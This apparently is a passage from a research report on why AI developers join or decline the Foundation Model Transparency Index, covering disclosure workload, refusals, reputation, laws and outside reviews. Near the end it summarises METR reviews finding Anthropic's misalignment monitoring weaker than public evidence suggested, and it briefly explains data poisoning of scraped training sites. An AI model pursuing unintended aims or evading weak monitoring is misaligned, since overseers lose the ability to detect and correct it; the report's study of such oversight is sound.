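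CDP's campaigns, in which investors ask companies that have not responded to disclose, come closer to separating the two. An investor's letter gives a company a reason to answer but no extra staff, so if capacity were the only obstacle, the letter should make little difference. Reggiori Wilkes (2023) reported for Reuters that 388 of nearly 1,500 high-impact companies, or about 26%, responded in the 2022 campaign. CDP said that direct contact from investors made a company 2.3 times more likely to disclose. Read as a simple ratio, this implies that about 11% would have responded anyway. So about 15% of the companies contacted seem to have lacked mainly a reason to find the time.

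The effect is larger for some subjects. In CDP's *2023 Non Disclosure Report*, biotech, health care and pharmaceutical companies that investors had asked about water responded at 7.6 times the rate of a control group. The figure for forests in the 2024 campaign was 6.8 times, according to Sustainable Investor's *CDP: Investors Key to Climate Action in 2024*.

These multiples probably overstate the effect, because CDP is measuring the success of its own campaigns and investors may contact the companies they expect to respond. About three-quarters of the companies in the 2022 campaign still sent nothing. Some may really have lacked capacity, but others probably had different reasons. *The motivations of Chinese firms in response to the Carbon Disclosure Project*, for example, finds that Chinese companies are less inclined to respond because of proprietary costs, the harm a company risks by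 revealing commercially valuable information.

### Questionnaire fatigue

A company may be able to answer one questionnaire but not twenty. For an article in Board Agenda (2017), a researcher examined 218 ESG initiatives and interviewed investors and companies in three European countries, holding 45 interviews in all. The article describes companies' reporting fatigue as a substantial and often overlooked burden, made worse by the lack of agreement between ratings. For *ESG rating and ranking initiatives*, the Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed more than 70 senior managers who answer ESG requests. Its *ESG Reporting* lists overlapping requests in different formats among managers' complaints, and notes that one request can involve communications, human resources, investor relations, legal and procurement staff.

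More recent figures suggest that companies respond to fatigue by dropping some of the raters. For ERM's *Rate the Raters 2025* (2025), the consultancy surveyed 386 sustainability staff in 39 countries between May and July 2025, of whom 206 completed the survey. It asked how many ESG raters their company actively deals with:

| Number of raters | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 1 or 2 | 12.4% | 15.9% |
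| 3 to 5 | 35.7% | 45% |
| 6 to 10 | 31.8% | 25.7% |
| More than 10 | 19.4% | 8.4% |

One respondent, who manages sustainability reporting at a utility, said team capacity was the limit and complained that raters often ask for data at the same time, or while the company is preparing its own report. The two surveys did not track a fixed group of companies, so part of the change may come from a different mix of respondents. Still, very few companies stopped answering raters altogether, and most seem to have chosen which raters were worth the time.

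AI companies may be doing the same. The Index, the Future of Life Institute's safety survey and other assessments all take time from a fairly small group of policy and technical staff. In mid-2025, four of the seven companies that received both the Index's request and the safety survey completed only one. A company that tells one assessor it is too busy may well be telling the truth, even if it has just answered another.

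### Making a report easier to write

The researchers made several changes in 2025 that should have reduced the work. Each helps with a different part of it.

Sample answers save companies from guessing what the assessors want, which was a common problem in 2024. They seem to have worked, as Wan and colleagues found that answers were more uniform and more to the point, and that almost every answer from IBM followed the format of the samples. But the researchers also urged companies to write self-contained answers instead of pointing to existing documents, which makes a report easier to read but takes longer to write. IBM, for instance, copied its risk scores into the report one by one.

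About a fifth of the indicators now ask for only the top five items, such as the five largest sources of licensed data. This saves a lot of work for a company with hundreds of data suppliers, although the company first has to work out which five are the largest. Wan and colleagues say they were lenient about how companies ranked the items.

A company now gets credit for naming whoever holds information it lacks, so it no longer needs to wait for a cloud provider or customer to answer. This largely solves the problem of data held outside the company and makes missing data a poor reason for sending no report at all.

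Accepting rough figures helps small companies in particular. *Position: Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) argues for voluntary energy reporting. It considers the objection that reporting is hardest on start-ups and independent researchers, who lack the systems to measure their energy use, and answers that coarse estimates are good enough. The Index similarly accepts an energy figure with one significant digit.

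AI developers can also use their own capable models to write the first draft, letting them search internal documents that outsiders never see. In the closest test, an AI agent doing assessors' work was good at finding scattered facts about a model's use but worse at questions that required close reading of technical documents. Newer models should do better at both, but someone still has to check the draft and approve its release. If AI cut the work on each indicator from three hours to one, the total in the example would fall from 420 hours to 220, and legal review's share would rise from 29% to 55%. AI drafting would therefore help a company that is short of writers more than one where answers are delayed by approval.

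Participation fell in 2025 despite these changes. The researchers introduced them together with a mostly new questionnaire, which added work, so the drop doesn't show that the changes failed. Their effect would be easier to judge in an edition that kept the same indicators.

### Does legal reporting free up staff?

A company that already reports to regulators might be able to reuse its answers in a voluntary assessment. Developers have had more to reuse since August 2025, when the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, its term for foundation models, took effect. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) lists what developers that release these models must provide: technical documentation, instructions for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Companies also publish information voluntarily. According to the *International AI Safety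 Report 2026* (2026), they now commonly publish test results and basic facts about a model in a model card or system card.

The overlap with the Index is partial. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) compared the Index's original 100 indicators with six government policies. The version of the AI Act that negotiators had agreed by then matched 30 indicators, and 57 indicators matched none of the six policies. In the 420-hour example, reusing 30 finished answers would save 90 hours, or about a fifth of the work. The saving could be larger if lawyers had already cleared those answers, but much of what the Act requires goes to regulators or business customers, and a company would have to review that material again before making it public.

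Legal reporting also takes up staff time, often that of the same people. ERM thinks this is probably why companies now deal with fewer raters. One head of sustainability told ERM that "preparing for the mandatory regulation is the biggest investment we have to make", and that other things had to give way. But for some companies, the two kinds of reporting are partly the same work. In the same survey, 63% of the 207 respondents who answered a question about regulation said that their company uses the process of answering raters to improve its data collection for legal compliance.

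The 2026 research on AI developers does not settle the matter. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes new reports on how developers use their own models in-house. According to the paper, after an initial set-up, each report should take comparatively few resources for a developer that already produces model cards and test results. Developers could also draw on the confidential quarterly risk reports that laws in California and New York require. This is reasonable, but the paper acknowledges that it did not analyse the time, staff and resources that companies would need.

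*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, finds that organisations that signed the EU's code of practice document their models only marginally better than those that did not. They do better mainly on subjects such as intended use and licensing, and much less so on training data and energy, where the Index's questions are hardest. If preparing for the Act had produced many publishable answers, the gap might have been larger. The comparison is a weak test, though, because the Act also binds developers that have not signed the code.

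The Act's effect on capacity may change over time. In the first year, a company has to set up its records, decide who is responsible and get its lawyers to agree on wording, all of which competes with voluntary requests. In later years it can update what it has. If so, the 2025 edition came when companies were busiest with this setup, just before the Act's duties took effect, and they should have more material ready for the 2026 edition. An increase in participation would fit this explanation, particularly if it came from developers that sell in the EU. If participation stays low even though much of the material already exists, it will be harder to blame a lack of capacity.

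## Refusals on other grounds

Wan and colleagues report that one company declined to take part in the 2025 edition, saying it does not view itself as an AI developer. Another declined because, it said, this type of transparency is not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. As with the "too busy" reply, the researchers paraphrase each reason in half a sentence and do not name the company. They present the reasons as examples, so other companies may have given different ones.

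### "We are not an AI developer"

The researchers meant to approach only companies with a new foundation model in 2025, so the company that gave this answer had probably released one. The company presumably meant that models are not its main business, or that it doesn't sell them.

A software company might train a model only to run features in its own products, without selling access or letting other businesses build on it. By a rough count, ten of the 100 indicators would then barely apply. For example, assessors ask which five outside products use the model, which five businesses use it, and what safeguards the developer offers to other developers. The company could reasonably worry that a low score would make it look secretive when it had nothing to report.

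However, a company can properly answer "none". In 2024, several companies answered the questions about data workers by saying they used none. Most of the other indicators still apply to a model that a company keeps for its own products. The people who wrote the training texts or labelled the examples have the same interest in how the company treated them, whether or not it sells the model.

The objection is fairer if the company adapted a model that someone else trained. The original developer then has the answers to most of the 34 upstream questions, and the company that adapted the model can do little more than name it.

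A company's main line of business is a poor test of whether it is a developer. Amazon, Google, IBM and Meta all had large businesses before they built foundation models, and all four wrote reports in 2025. The EU's AI Act also applies to any company that makes its models available on the EU market, whatever else it sells. A better test is whether the company trained the model itself and whether people outside the company use it, directly or through a product. If both are true, the company can answer most of the questionnaire and mark the rest as not applicable.

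### Telling business customers in private

A business buying access to a model can question the developer before signing, and the developer can answer under a confidentiality agreement. A private answer can be more useful than a public one because it can cover the customer's planned use and include details the developer would not publish. On this view, a public report mostly helps competitors.

The Index's researchers accept part of this argument. Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* reported in 2023 that the researchers advised large customers to press for more transparency when negotiating contracts. They also suggested that customers team up, presumably because one customer alone may not have enough bargaining power. Private answers also don't reach people outside the contract, such as data workers, authors, or a person whose loan application a customer's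 system turns down.

The 2025 scores are the best evidence against the objection. The researchers used public information to class each company by whether it has a mobile app on the Google Play Store and whether it runs its own API, which lets other companies' software use its model. They counted a company with only an API as business-focused and one with only an app as consumer-focused.

| Main customers | Companies | Average score | Wrote their own report |
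|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 68.0 | 4 of 4 |
| Both | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 30.3 | 2 of 7 |
| Consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 22.5 | 1 of 2 |

IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) had the three highest scores. Business-focused companies led the others by the most on the upstream indicators, where they earned around five times as many points.

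Some of the gap comes from who wrote the reports. Company-prepared reports score about twice as high as assessor-prepared ones, and all four business-focused companies wrote their own. But the gap remains large among the seven companies that wrote their own reports, at 68 for the business-focused ones and 36 for Google, Meta and OpenAI. Amazon is the exception, scoring 39, between OpenAI's 35 and Google's 41.

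These scores show that an enterprise-focused company can be very open and stay in business, but not that openness would suit every such company. The company that raised the objection is probably among those without a score, and companies with more to lose from disclosure may be the ones that decline.

Customer confidentiality is a more specific worry. Assessors ask for the five largest government contracts and the top five businesses that use the model, and some customers may not want to be named publicly. But an enterprise-focused company can do well on these questions without breaking a promise to its customers. On the seven indicators about a model's users and impact, IBM and Writer earned six points each and AI21 Labs five, while Amazon earned none. A company whose contracts forbid disclosure can usually earn the point by saying so, as IBM did for licensed data.

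### Amazon's objection to the timing

Amazon came last in the first edition, in October 2023, with a score of 12. It objected to this score rather than declining a request for a report. Its spokesperson, Nathan Strauss, told Axios that the model, Titan Text, was still in private preview, available only to selected customers, and that it was "premature" to judge a model's transparency before general release.

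Amazon's objection had some merit, because a developer may publish much of its documentation only when it releases a model to everyone, and until then it has few users to report on. Assessors who rely on public sources will find little before that release, even if the developer plans to publish a lot.

The objection is weaker for the upstream indicators. By the time customers can try a model, the developer has trained it and knows what data and computing power it used. The developer also decides how long a preview lasts, so if previews were exempt, it could put off an assessment indefinitely while selected customers used the model.

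Amazon took part in 2024 and 2025, once the timing was no longer a problem. This fits a sincere complaint about timing, although the bad publicity of 2023 could also have persuaded it to take part. Amazon wrote a report for the 2024 edition and scored 41. In 2025 it wrote another, on its Nova Premier model, and scored 39, the sixth-highest of the 13 companies. Its 29-point rise between the first two editions doesn't show which explanation is right, because the average for all companies rose by 21 points when they began to supply their own information.

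Amazon's openness varied after that. In 2024 it said it would notify customers of new Titan versions and give them time to switch, but in 2025 it said it does not publicly disclose versioning protocols for its Nova models.

The objection should come up less often now that companies choose their flagship in consultation with the researchers. Companies may instead complain that the results are out of date, since the 2025 edition covered flagships chosen as of May but came out in December.

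### Leaving single questions unanswered

Some reports state openly, indicator by indicator, what the company keeps back:

| Company | Score | Indicators with a statement of non-disclosure | Other points lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 39 | 33 | 28 |
| Google | 41 | 30 | 29 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 27 | 27 |

The last column shows the points each company missed minus its statements of non-disclosure. Open refusals account for at most a little over half of the missed points. The companies lost the rest in other ways, for example with answers that the assessors found too vague.

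Anthropic used the same sentence for all 27, saying that the information is proprietary and kept private to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. An outsider can't do much with a reason that is identical for every question, but can test the indicator-specific reasons that Google sometimes gave.

**Trade secrets.** Google declined to say how much computation it used for training. It argued that competitors could combine this figure with others, such as the model's size, to work out its methods. The arithmetic supports Google here. A common rule of thumb for standard models is:

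training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. If a developer reported 6 × 10²⁴ operations and 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens, anyone could estimate the model's size:

6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 10¹³) = 10¹¹, or 100 billion parameters

But this is an argument for withholding only two of the three figures, since one alone does not reveal the others. Google earned no points for any of the three. IBM and Writer both disclosed their training computation, so disclosure is possible. It may hurt Google more, though, because competitors probably have more to learn from a frontier model. Wan and colleagues find that developers are most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, took the most computation.

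Google also warned that such figures could help attackers reverse-engineer its models. But security concerns need not rule out every answer. Google and Anthropic both earned the point for describing how they protect their models' weights from theft, a subject that might seem especially sensitive.

Google gave the risk of **data poisoning** as a reason for saying little about its training data. An attacker who knows which websites a developer collects text from can plant material there to change how a future model behaves. This is a good reason not to name small sites, or sites that anyone can edit, but not to withhold totals, since an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how many tokens the data contains or what share of them is in German. Google earned none of the five points for the size, languages, subjects, accessibility and replicability of its data.

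**No agreed method of measurement.** Google said that the industry has no standard way to report environmental impact. This is a serious problem for carbon emissions. Meta reported 1,999 tonnes for training Llama 4 based on where the electricity was used, and zero after accounting for its purchases of clean energy. AI21 Labs gave a range of 2 to 300 tonnes in 2024.

The problem is much smaller for electricity. AI21 Labs' estimate for the same model was 570,000 to 760,000 kWh, a far narrower range. Google trains on its own computers, so it should be able to give the rough figure the energy indicator requires.

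Google's other reasons were that the total cost of its model is highly confidential and that some distribution channels and downstream effects are complex to measure.

### Lawsuits over training data

Companies disclose least about their training data. On average they earned 15% of the points for disclosing the properties of their data and 31% for disclosing how they acquired it. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

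Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness here. None of the company statements they quote mentions lawsuits, but their inference is plausible. An author who learns that a developer used a particular collection of books can check whether their own are in it, and then sue. In 2025 Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A lawyer who weighs a risk of that size against one point in the Index will advise against disclosure, even if the company believes it acted lawfully.

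Secrecy offers limited protection, though, because someone who is already suing may be able to obtain the information through the court. It mainly prevents claims that nobody has brought yet. Copyright also does not explain why a company withholds its energy use or organisational chart. Some developers do disclose how they acquire data. IBM earned all 12 points for data acquisition, and AI21 Labs earned 11.

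Fear of liability may also affect answers about risk. Only four of the 13 companies published risk tests when they released their model, far fewer than published capability tests. The researchers note that good capability results help to sell a model, whereas a published risk could help a harmed customer sue.

### Why decline the whole assessment?

The companies that declined could have sent incomplete reports, as Google did. None has publicly explained why it didn't, so the possible reasons below are inferences.

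The first ground is the expected score. In 2025, reports prepared by companies averaged 54 and those prepared by assessors averaged 25, so a company that expects the researchers to score it anyway will probably do better by taking part. Taking part explains only some of this gap, because more open companies are also more likely to write reports. On six indicators that depend on material the company must already have made public, participants averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. A company that expects to be left out of the results if it declines can avoid being scored, whereas submitting a half-empty report would place it far below IBM in the table.

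A report also creates a record that others can use against the company later, for example to show that it has become more secretive. A company that has never answered avoids that comparison. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither gave the equivalent information in 2025, and Wan and colleagues printed the old and new answers side by side.

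Legal caution points the same way, because every answer in a company-prepared report is a new statement that a court or regulator might quote.

Finally, a company may object on principle, saying that it isn't an AI developer or that the questions don't suit businesses like its own. Answering some of the questions would undermine that objection.

Several large companies nevertheless gave partial answers. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit concerned with AI safety. All four wrote reports and scored between 31 and 41. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid the lowest ranks but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Microsoft belongs to the same forum and declined, so the incentive to avoid a low rank evidently isn't strong enough for every member.

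### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

A company may also decline an assessment because a government asks it to. In September 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that leading developers voluntarily allow to test their models before release.

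Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, which it designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September for approved organisations only. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. The institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model at about the same time.

Neither side described this as a refusal. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. The announcement did not explain why the British testers were not among the first to get access. The UK's Cabinet Office told the press that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

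In June, the US government temporarily barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's earlier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Kelly recalled in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).

Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report. A senior US official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

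The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Anthropic may have had less choice than "declined" suggests. If the White House had made its request by 1 September, the company was probably complying with its own government. The published accounts don't date that request, and Anthropic has not publicly given this as its reason. The official's description of the policy is also hard to reconcile with the British tests of Astra, unless US officials had reviewed that model first.

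The arrangement changed again within weeks, when the UK government said on 12 October that the institute would keep its access to models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the UK had worked closely with the US to secure this. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be realistic about how long any such deal will last.

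The two governments appear to have decided the matter between themselves. More time or an easier test would probably have made no difference, and a lack of willingness at Anthropic may not have been the obstacle. The Index reports no case like this. A government has less reason to intervene when a company only fills in a questionnaire.

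## What makes a company agree

Companies have given fewer public reasons for taking part in the Index than for staying out. According to Bommasani and colleagues, some developers told the researchers in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. This is the only motive on record that comes from the companies themselves; the others are inferred from the scores, studies of older indices and how companies treat other assessors.

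### Customers

A business that builds on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks. If a bank's chatbot gives bad advice, the customer will complain to the bank rather than to the developer. The bank therefore has reason to ask how the developer trained and tested the model, and a public report lets the developer answer many such customers at once. Wan and colleagues think this gives developers that sell to businesses a stronger incentive to be open, because ordinary consumers can do little with details of training data. IBM advertises its openness. On its page for the Granite models, it claims that "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust" and mentions that some other models were trained on pirated data.

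The developers' own explanation is the most direct evidence for any motive, but Bommasani and colleagues don't name the developers or say how many there were. The explanation fits what companies disclosed that year. They earned 89% of the points for documentation aimed at businesses that build on their models, and only 7% for giving outsiders access to training data. However, this documentation is also easier and safer to publish, so companies might have favoured it even if no customer had asked for it.

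The 2025 results look stronger, but they depend partly on which companies the researchers chose to score. All four business-focused companies with a score had written a report, compared with three of the other nine. If seven of the 13 companies had been picked at random to write reports, all four business-focused companies would be among them about 5% of the time. But the researchers chose which six non-participants to score, and none of them was business-focused. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, declined in both years and is missing from the comparison.

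However, other developers told the researchers in 2024 that they share much more with customers in private than they can publicly. If customers ask such a developer more questions, they may only get more confidential answers. Customers are most likely to get a company to take part in the Index if they ask for the public report itself, for example as a condition of a contract.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments use their contracts in this way. The US government buys enough to influence how a whole industry sells its products. A contract term also avoids the free-speech objections to a law that compels companies to publish, since a developer that dislikes the term doesn't have to bid.

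### Reputation

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Microsoft has a 2025 score: Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31). All five scored well below the top three companies (66 or more) and well above the bottom three (under 20). Wan and colleagues place them fourth to eighth, although by the final scores Meta is ninth, one point behind DeepSeek.

The explanation that large companies avoid low ranks but have little incentive to aim higher makes strategic sense. A famous company near the bottom can expect bad press, but to climb from the middle to the top it has to publish information that competitors and people bringing legal claims can use.

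The pattern is unlikely to be pure chance. There are 21 ways to fit five companies into the seven middle places, and 1,287 ways to fit them into all 13:

21 ÷ 1,287 ≈ 0.016, or about 1.6%

This overstates the case somewhat, because the researchers noticed the pattern after they had the scores. The pattern also covers only five companies, so a change in one company's score could break it. Meta lost 29 points between 2024 and 2025, and another drop half that size would put it in the bottom group.

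A bigger problem is that the same scores could arise even if no company considered its rank. Forum members did considerably worse than other companies on the upstream indicators and slightly better on the downstream ones. Large companies have the staff to write usage and privacy policies, which earns them downstream points, but they closely guard their data and computing figures, which loses them upstream points and leaves them with a middling score.

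The companies in the middle also weren't always the same. In 2023, Meta had the highest score and Amazon the lowest. Neither had joined the Forum yet, but both were already very large companies with reputations to protect. Amazon was still second from the bottom in 2024.

Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. For each pair of companies, they counted the indicators on which both earned the point or both missed it. Among members, Anthropic and OpenAI matched on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. But Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not members, matched on 88, and Meta matched each of the other four members on fewer than 70. If the Forum were coordinating disclosures, Meta should match them more often.

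Reputation remains a plausible motive, and Amazon's return after its poor score in 2023 is also consistent with it. The scores of the five Forum members add little support, and Anthropic scored highest among them without writing a report.

### Being named in public

Older indices offer better evidence that companies care about their scores. Ranking Digital Rights, a US-based project, scores large internet and telecoms companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Like the Index in 2023, it relies on public statements and shows each company its preliminary results. According to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, this lets companies see which policies they could easily disclose or improve.

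Kogen, a media researcher at Temple University, evaluated the project in 2018 and reported the results in *From Statistics to Stories* (2024, first published in 2022). Of the 22 companies then in the ranking, 15 had discussed their preliminary results with the project's staff, and 11 gave Kogen an interview. Kogen also interviewed one company outside the ranking. Eight of the 12 said they had changed their public disclosures to match the project's recommendations.

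Kogen concludes that most of the ranked companies want a good score, and that the project has had at least a limited effect on what they disclose. Companies that agree to an interview are probably more responsive than the rest. If none of the 11 companies that weren't interviewed changed anything, seven or eight of the 22 did, about a third. The project also hired Kogen to do the evaluation, which the US State Department required because it was one of the project's funders.

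Campaigners seem to have played a limited part. For Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (2022), Kogen interviewed 14 civil society groups. Only five were using the organization's data as evidence of corporate wrongdoing or thought they probably would. Seven knew the ranking and considered it highly relevant, but had used it only superficially. Kogen explains that small, overworked groups felt lost among tens of thousands of data points. Companies were changing their disclosures anyway, which suggests that comparison with competitors can influence them without much campaigning. Kogen did not test this directly, and investors may also have applied pressure. Ranking Digital Rights says that investors have used its data in shareholder resolutions, and that it helped draft one at Meta on the human rights effects of targeted advertising.

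Nine of the 13 companies the Index scored in 2025 (69%) either wrote a report or responded to their scores, a similar share to the 15 of 22 (68%) that talked to Ranking Digital Rights. Anthropic and DeepSeek didn't write reports but did respond to their scores, so scoring a company may prompt cooperation that an invitation doesn't.

Unlike Kogen's study, a follow-up audit of face recognition included a comparison with companies that nobody had named before. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii that classify faces as male or female. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the three again and added systems from Amazon and Kairos.

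The three companies named in the first audit released new versions of their systems within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of this group, respectively. Industry-wide progress would not easily explain such a gap, so public naming probably had an effect. However, the comparison covers only five companies, and the auditors did not assign them to the two groups at random.

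The result applies only partly to the Index. A company can fix an error rate by retraining its model, which also improves the product and reveals nothing to competitors. Disclosing training data doesn't improve the product and may lead to a lawsuit. The auditors also didn't need the companies' cooperation to run their tests, so the result is better evidence of how a company reacts to a bad score than of whether it will fill in a questionnaire.

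Bommasani and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for the Index. The eight developers scored in 2023 gained 19 points on average in 2024. Naming may not explain this gain, because the six newcomers scored only about one point less than those eight. But the newcomers had been able to read the 2023 questions and results, so the first edition may have influenced them as well. All 14 had agreed to take part, so the comparison can't show how naming affects a company that would rather not take part.

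### Staff and routines inside the company

Bommasani and colleagues expect the Index to help employees who want their company to publish more. For example, an engineer who wants to release the energy figure for a training run can show a lawyer which details earn the point for that indicator, when the company has to supply them and which competitors have already done so, instead of having to argue that publication brings some vague public benefit. In 2024, at least one developer earned the point on 96 of the 100 indicators, and two or more did on 89, so an employee could find a precedent for almost any disclosure.

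This is a sensible account of how a published target could work, but there is little evidence for it. Bommasani and colleagues cite no employee who used the Index this way. Aleph Alpha and Stability AI made significant changes to their model cards during the 2024 round, but outsiders can't tell whether staff or the chief executive pushed for them.

Habit is a better-supported explanation. Wan and colleagues report that companies developed internal processes for the 2024 edition, which may help explain why every participant in 2025 had taken part before.

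But an established process doesn't give a company a reason to use it. At least four companies that had one in 2024 were asked again in 2025 and submitted nothing. AI21 Labs did submit a report, but left out its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions. It had reported all three the year before, so it evidently knew how to produce such figures. Habit probably helps keep willing companies in the Index, but it can't explain why any company joined.

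### Laws and government commitments

Governments could make a public assessment more attractive to companies by encouraging openness, or make it redundant by creating other channels for the same information. The EU's AI Act might have either effect. Under its Code of Practice, signatories document their models mainly for regulators and business customers, but the Code also encourages them to consider publishing some or all of that information. Wan and colleagues expect some companies to follow this advice to stay on good terms with the regulator. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, helped write the Code.

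The Code has already influenced what some companies publish. Google, for example, added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, in line with the Code's own list. Its effect on participation is harder to see:

| Position on the Code | Scored in 2025 | Wrote a report |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in full or in part | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Not signed | 5 | 2 (40%) |

The difference is small, and the Code can't have caused much of it, because it came out after companies had written their reports. Companies inclined to be open may well do both. The 2026 edition will be a better test.

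California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most computationally demanding models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes outside evaluators' role. Developers must report serious safety incidents to a state agency, and the law protects whistleblowers. A company that complies will have ready answers to several of the Index's questions about risk, but the law doesn't require it to disclose data workers' pay, water use or the sources of training data.

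Voluntary promises to a government have less influence. By the end of 2024, 16 companies had signed commitments with the Biden administration that included protecting their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 11 of the 16 had published nothing about how they were keeping that promise. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time. The two groups of companies differ, but a direct, scored question seems to have prompted disclosures that the promise alone had not.

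Signing those commitments is also a weak predictor of whether a company will join the Index. Five of the 12 signatories that the researchers approached in 2025 wrote reports (42%), compared with two of the ten other named companies (20%). A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 27% of the time.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026, goes further on outside scrutiny by committing signatories to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The Index's researchers had approached all six in 2025, but only Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote reports.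 The White House has therefore obtained a promise from companies the Index could not recruit, including Nvidia, which had declined.

An auditor could make the Index more useful by checking figures that its researchers cannot verify. But the companies have not promised to publish everything an auditor finds, and a busy company could argue that one outside review is enough. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour confidential disclosure. It finds that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

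The new rules replace little of what the Index covers. They could still draw companies' attention away from it, because a regulator can impose penalties and the White House can apply political pressure, while the Index's researchers can do neither.

### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic recently agreed to an outside review that turned out to be critical. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, in the company's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because the company's safeguards were strong. They called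 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any passage. Anthropic therefore took little risk when it agreed to the review. It redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. Allowing the criticism to be published is better evidence of willingness than agreeing to the review, although a veto might have embarrassed the company if it had become known.

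Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which came out five days before the review, gives the company's reasons for working with outsiders. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information, such as computing and training details, could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show such material to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.

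This fits Anthropic's behaviour towards the Index, which makes everything a company discloses public. Anthropic withheld some answers, calling them proprietary, and in 2025 it earned none of the nine points for computing resources. Its willingness to share information of this kind seems to depend heavily on whether the information will stay confidential.

Government pressure may have contributed, since Anthropic mentions the White House accord in the same announcement. But it can't have been the original motive, because the company had already worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year and had publicly committed in September to stronger outside assessment.

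The October review was fairly light, and its reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic gave METR much more material for a later assessment, but also withheld more from the public. That assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which depended on redacted material.

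A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again disagreed with the company in part. METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this second unwelcome judgement while keeping much of the evidence private. Readers must therefore trust METR on the redacted material, whereas anyone can read an answer in the Index and dispute its score.

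### Public support for transparency

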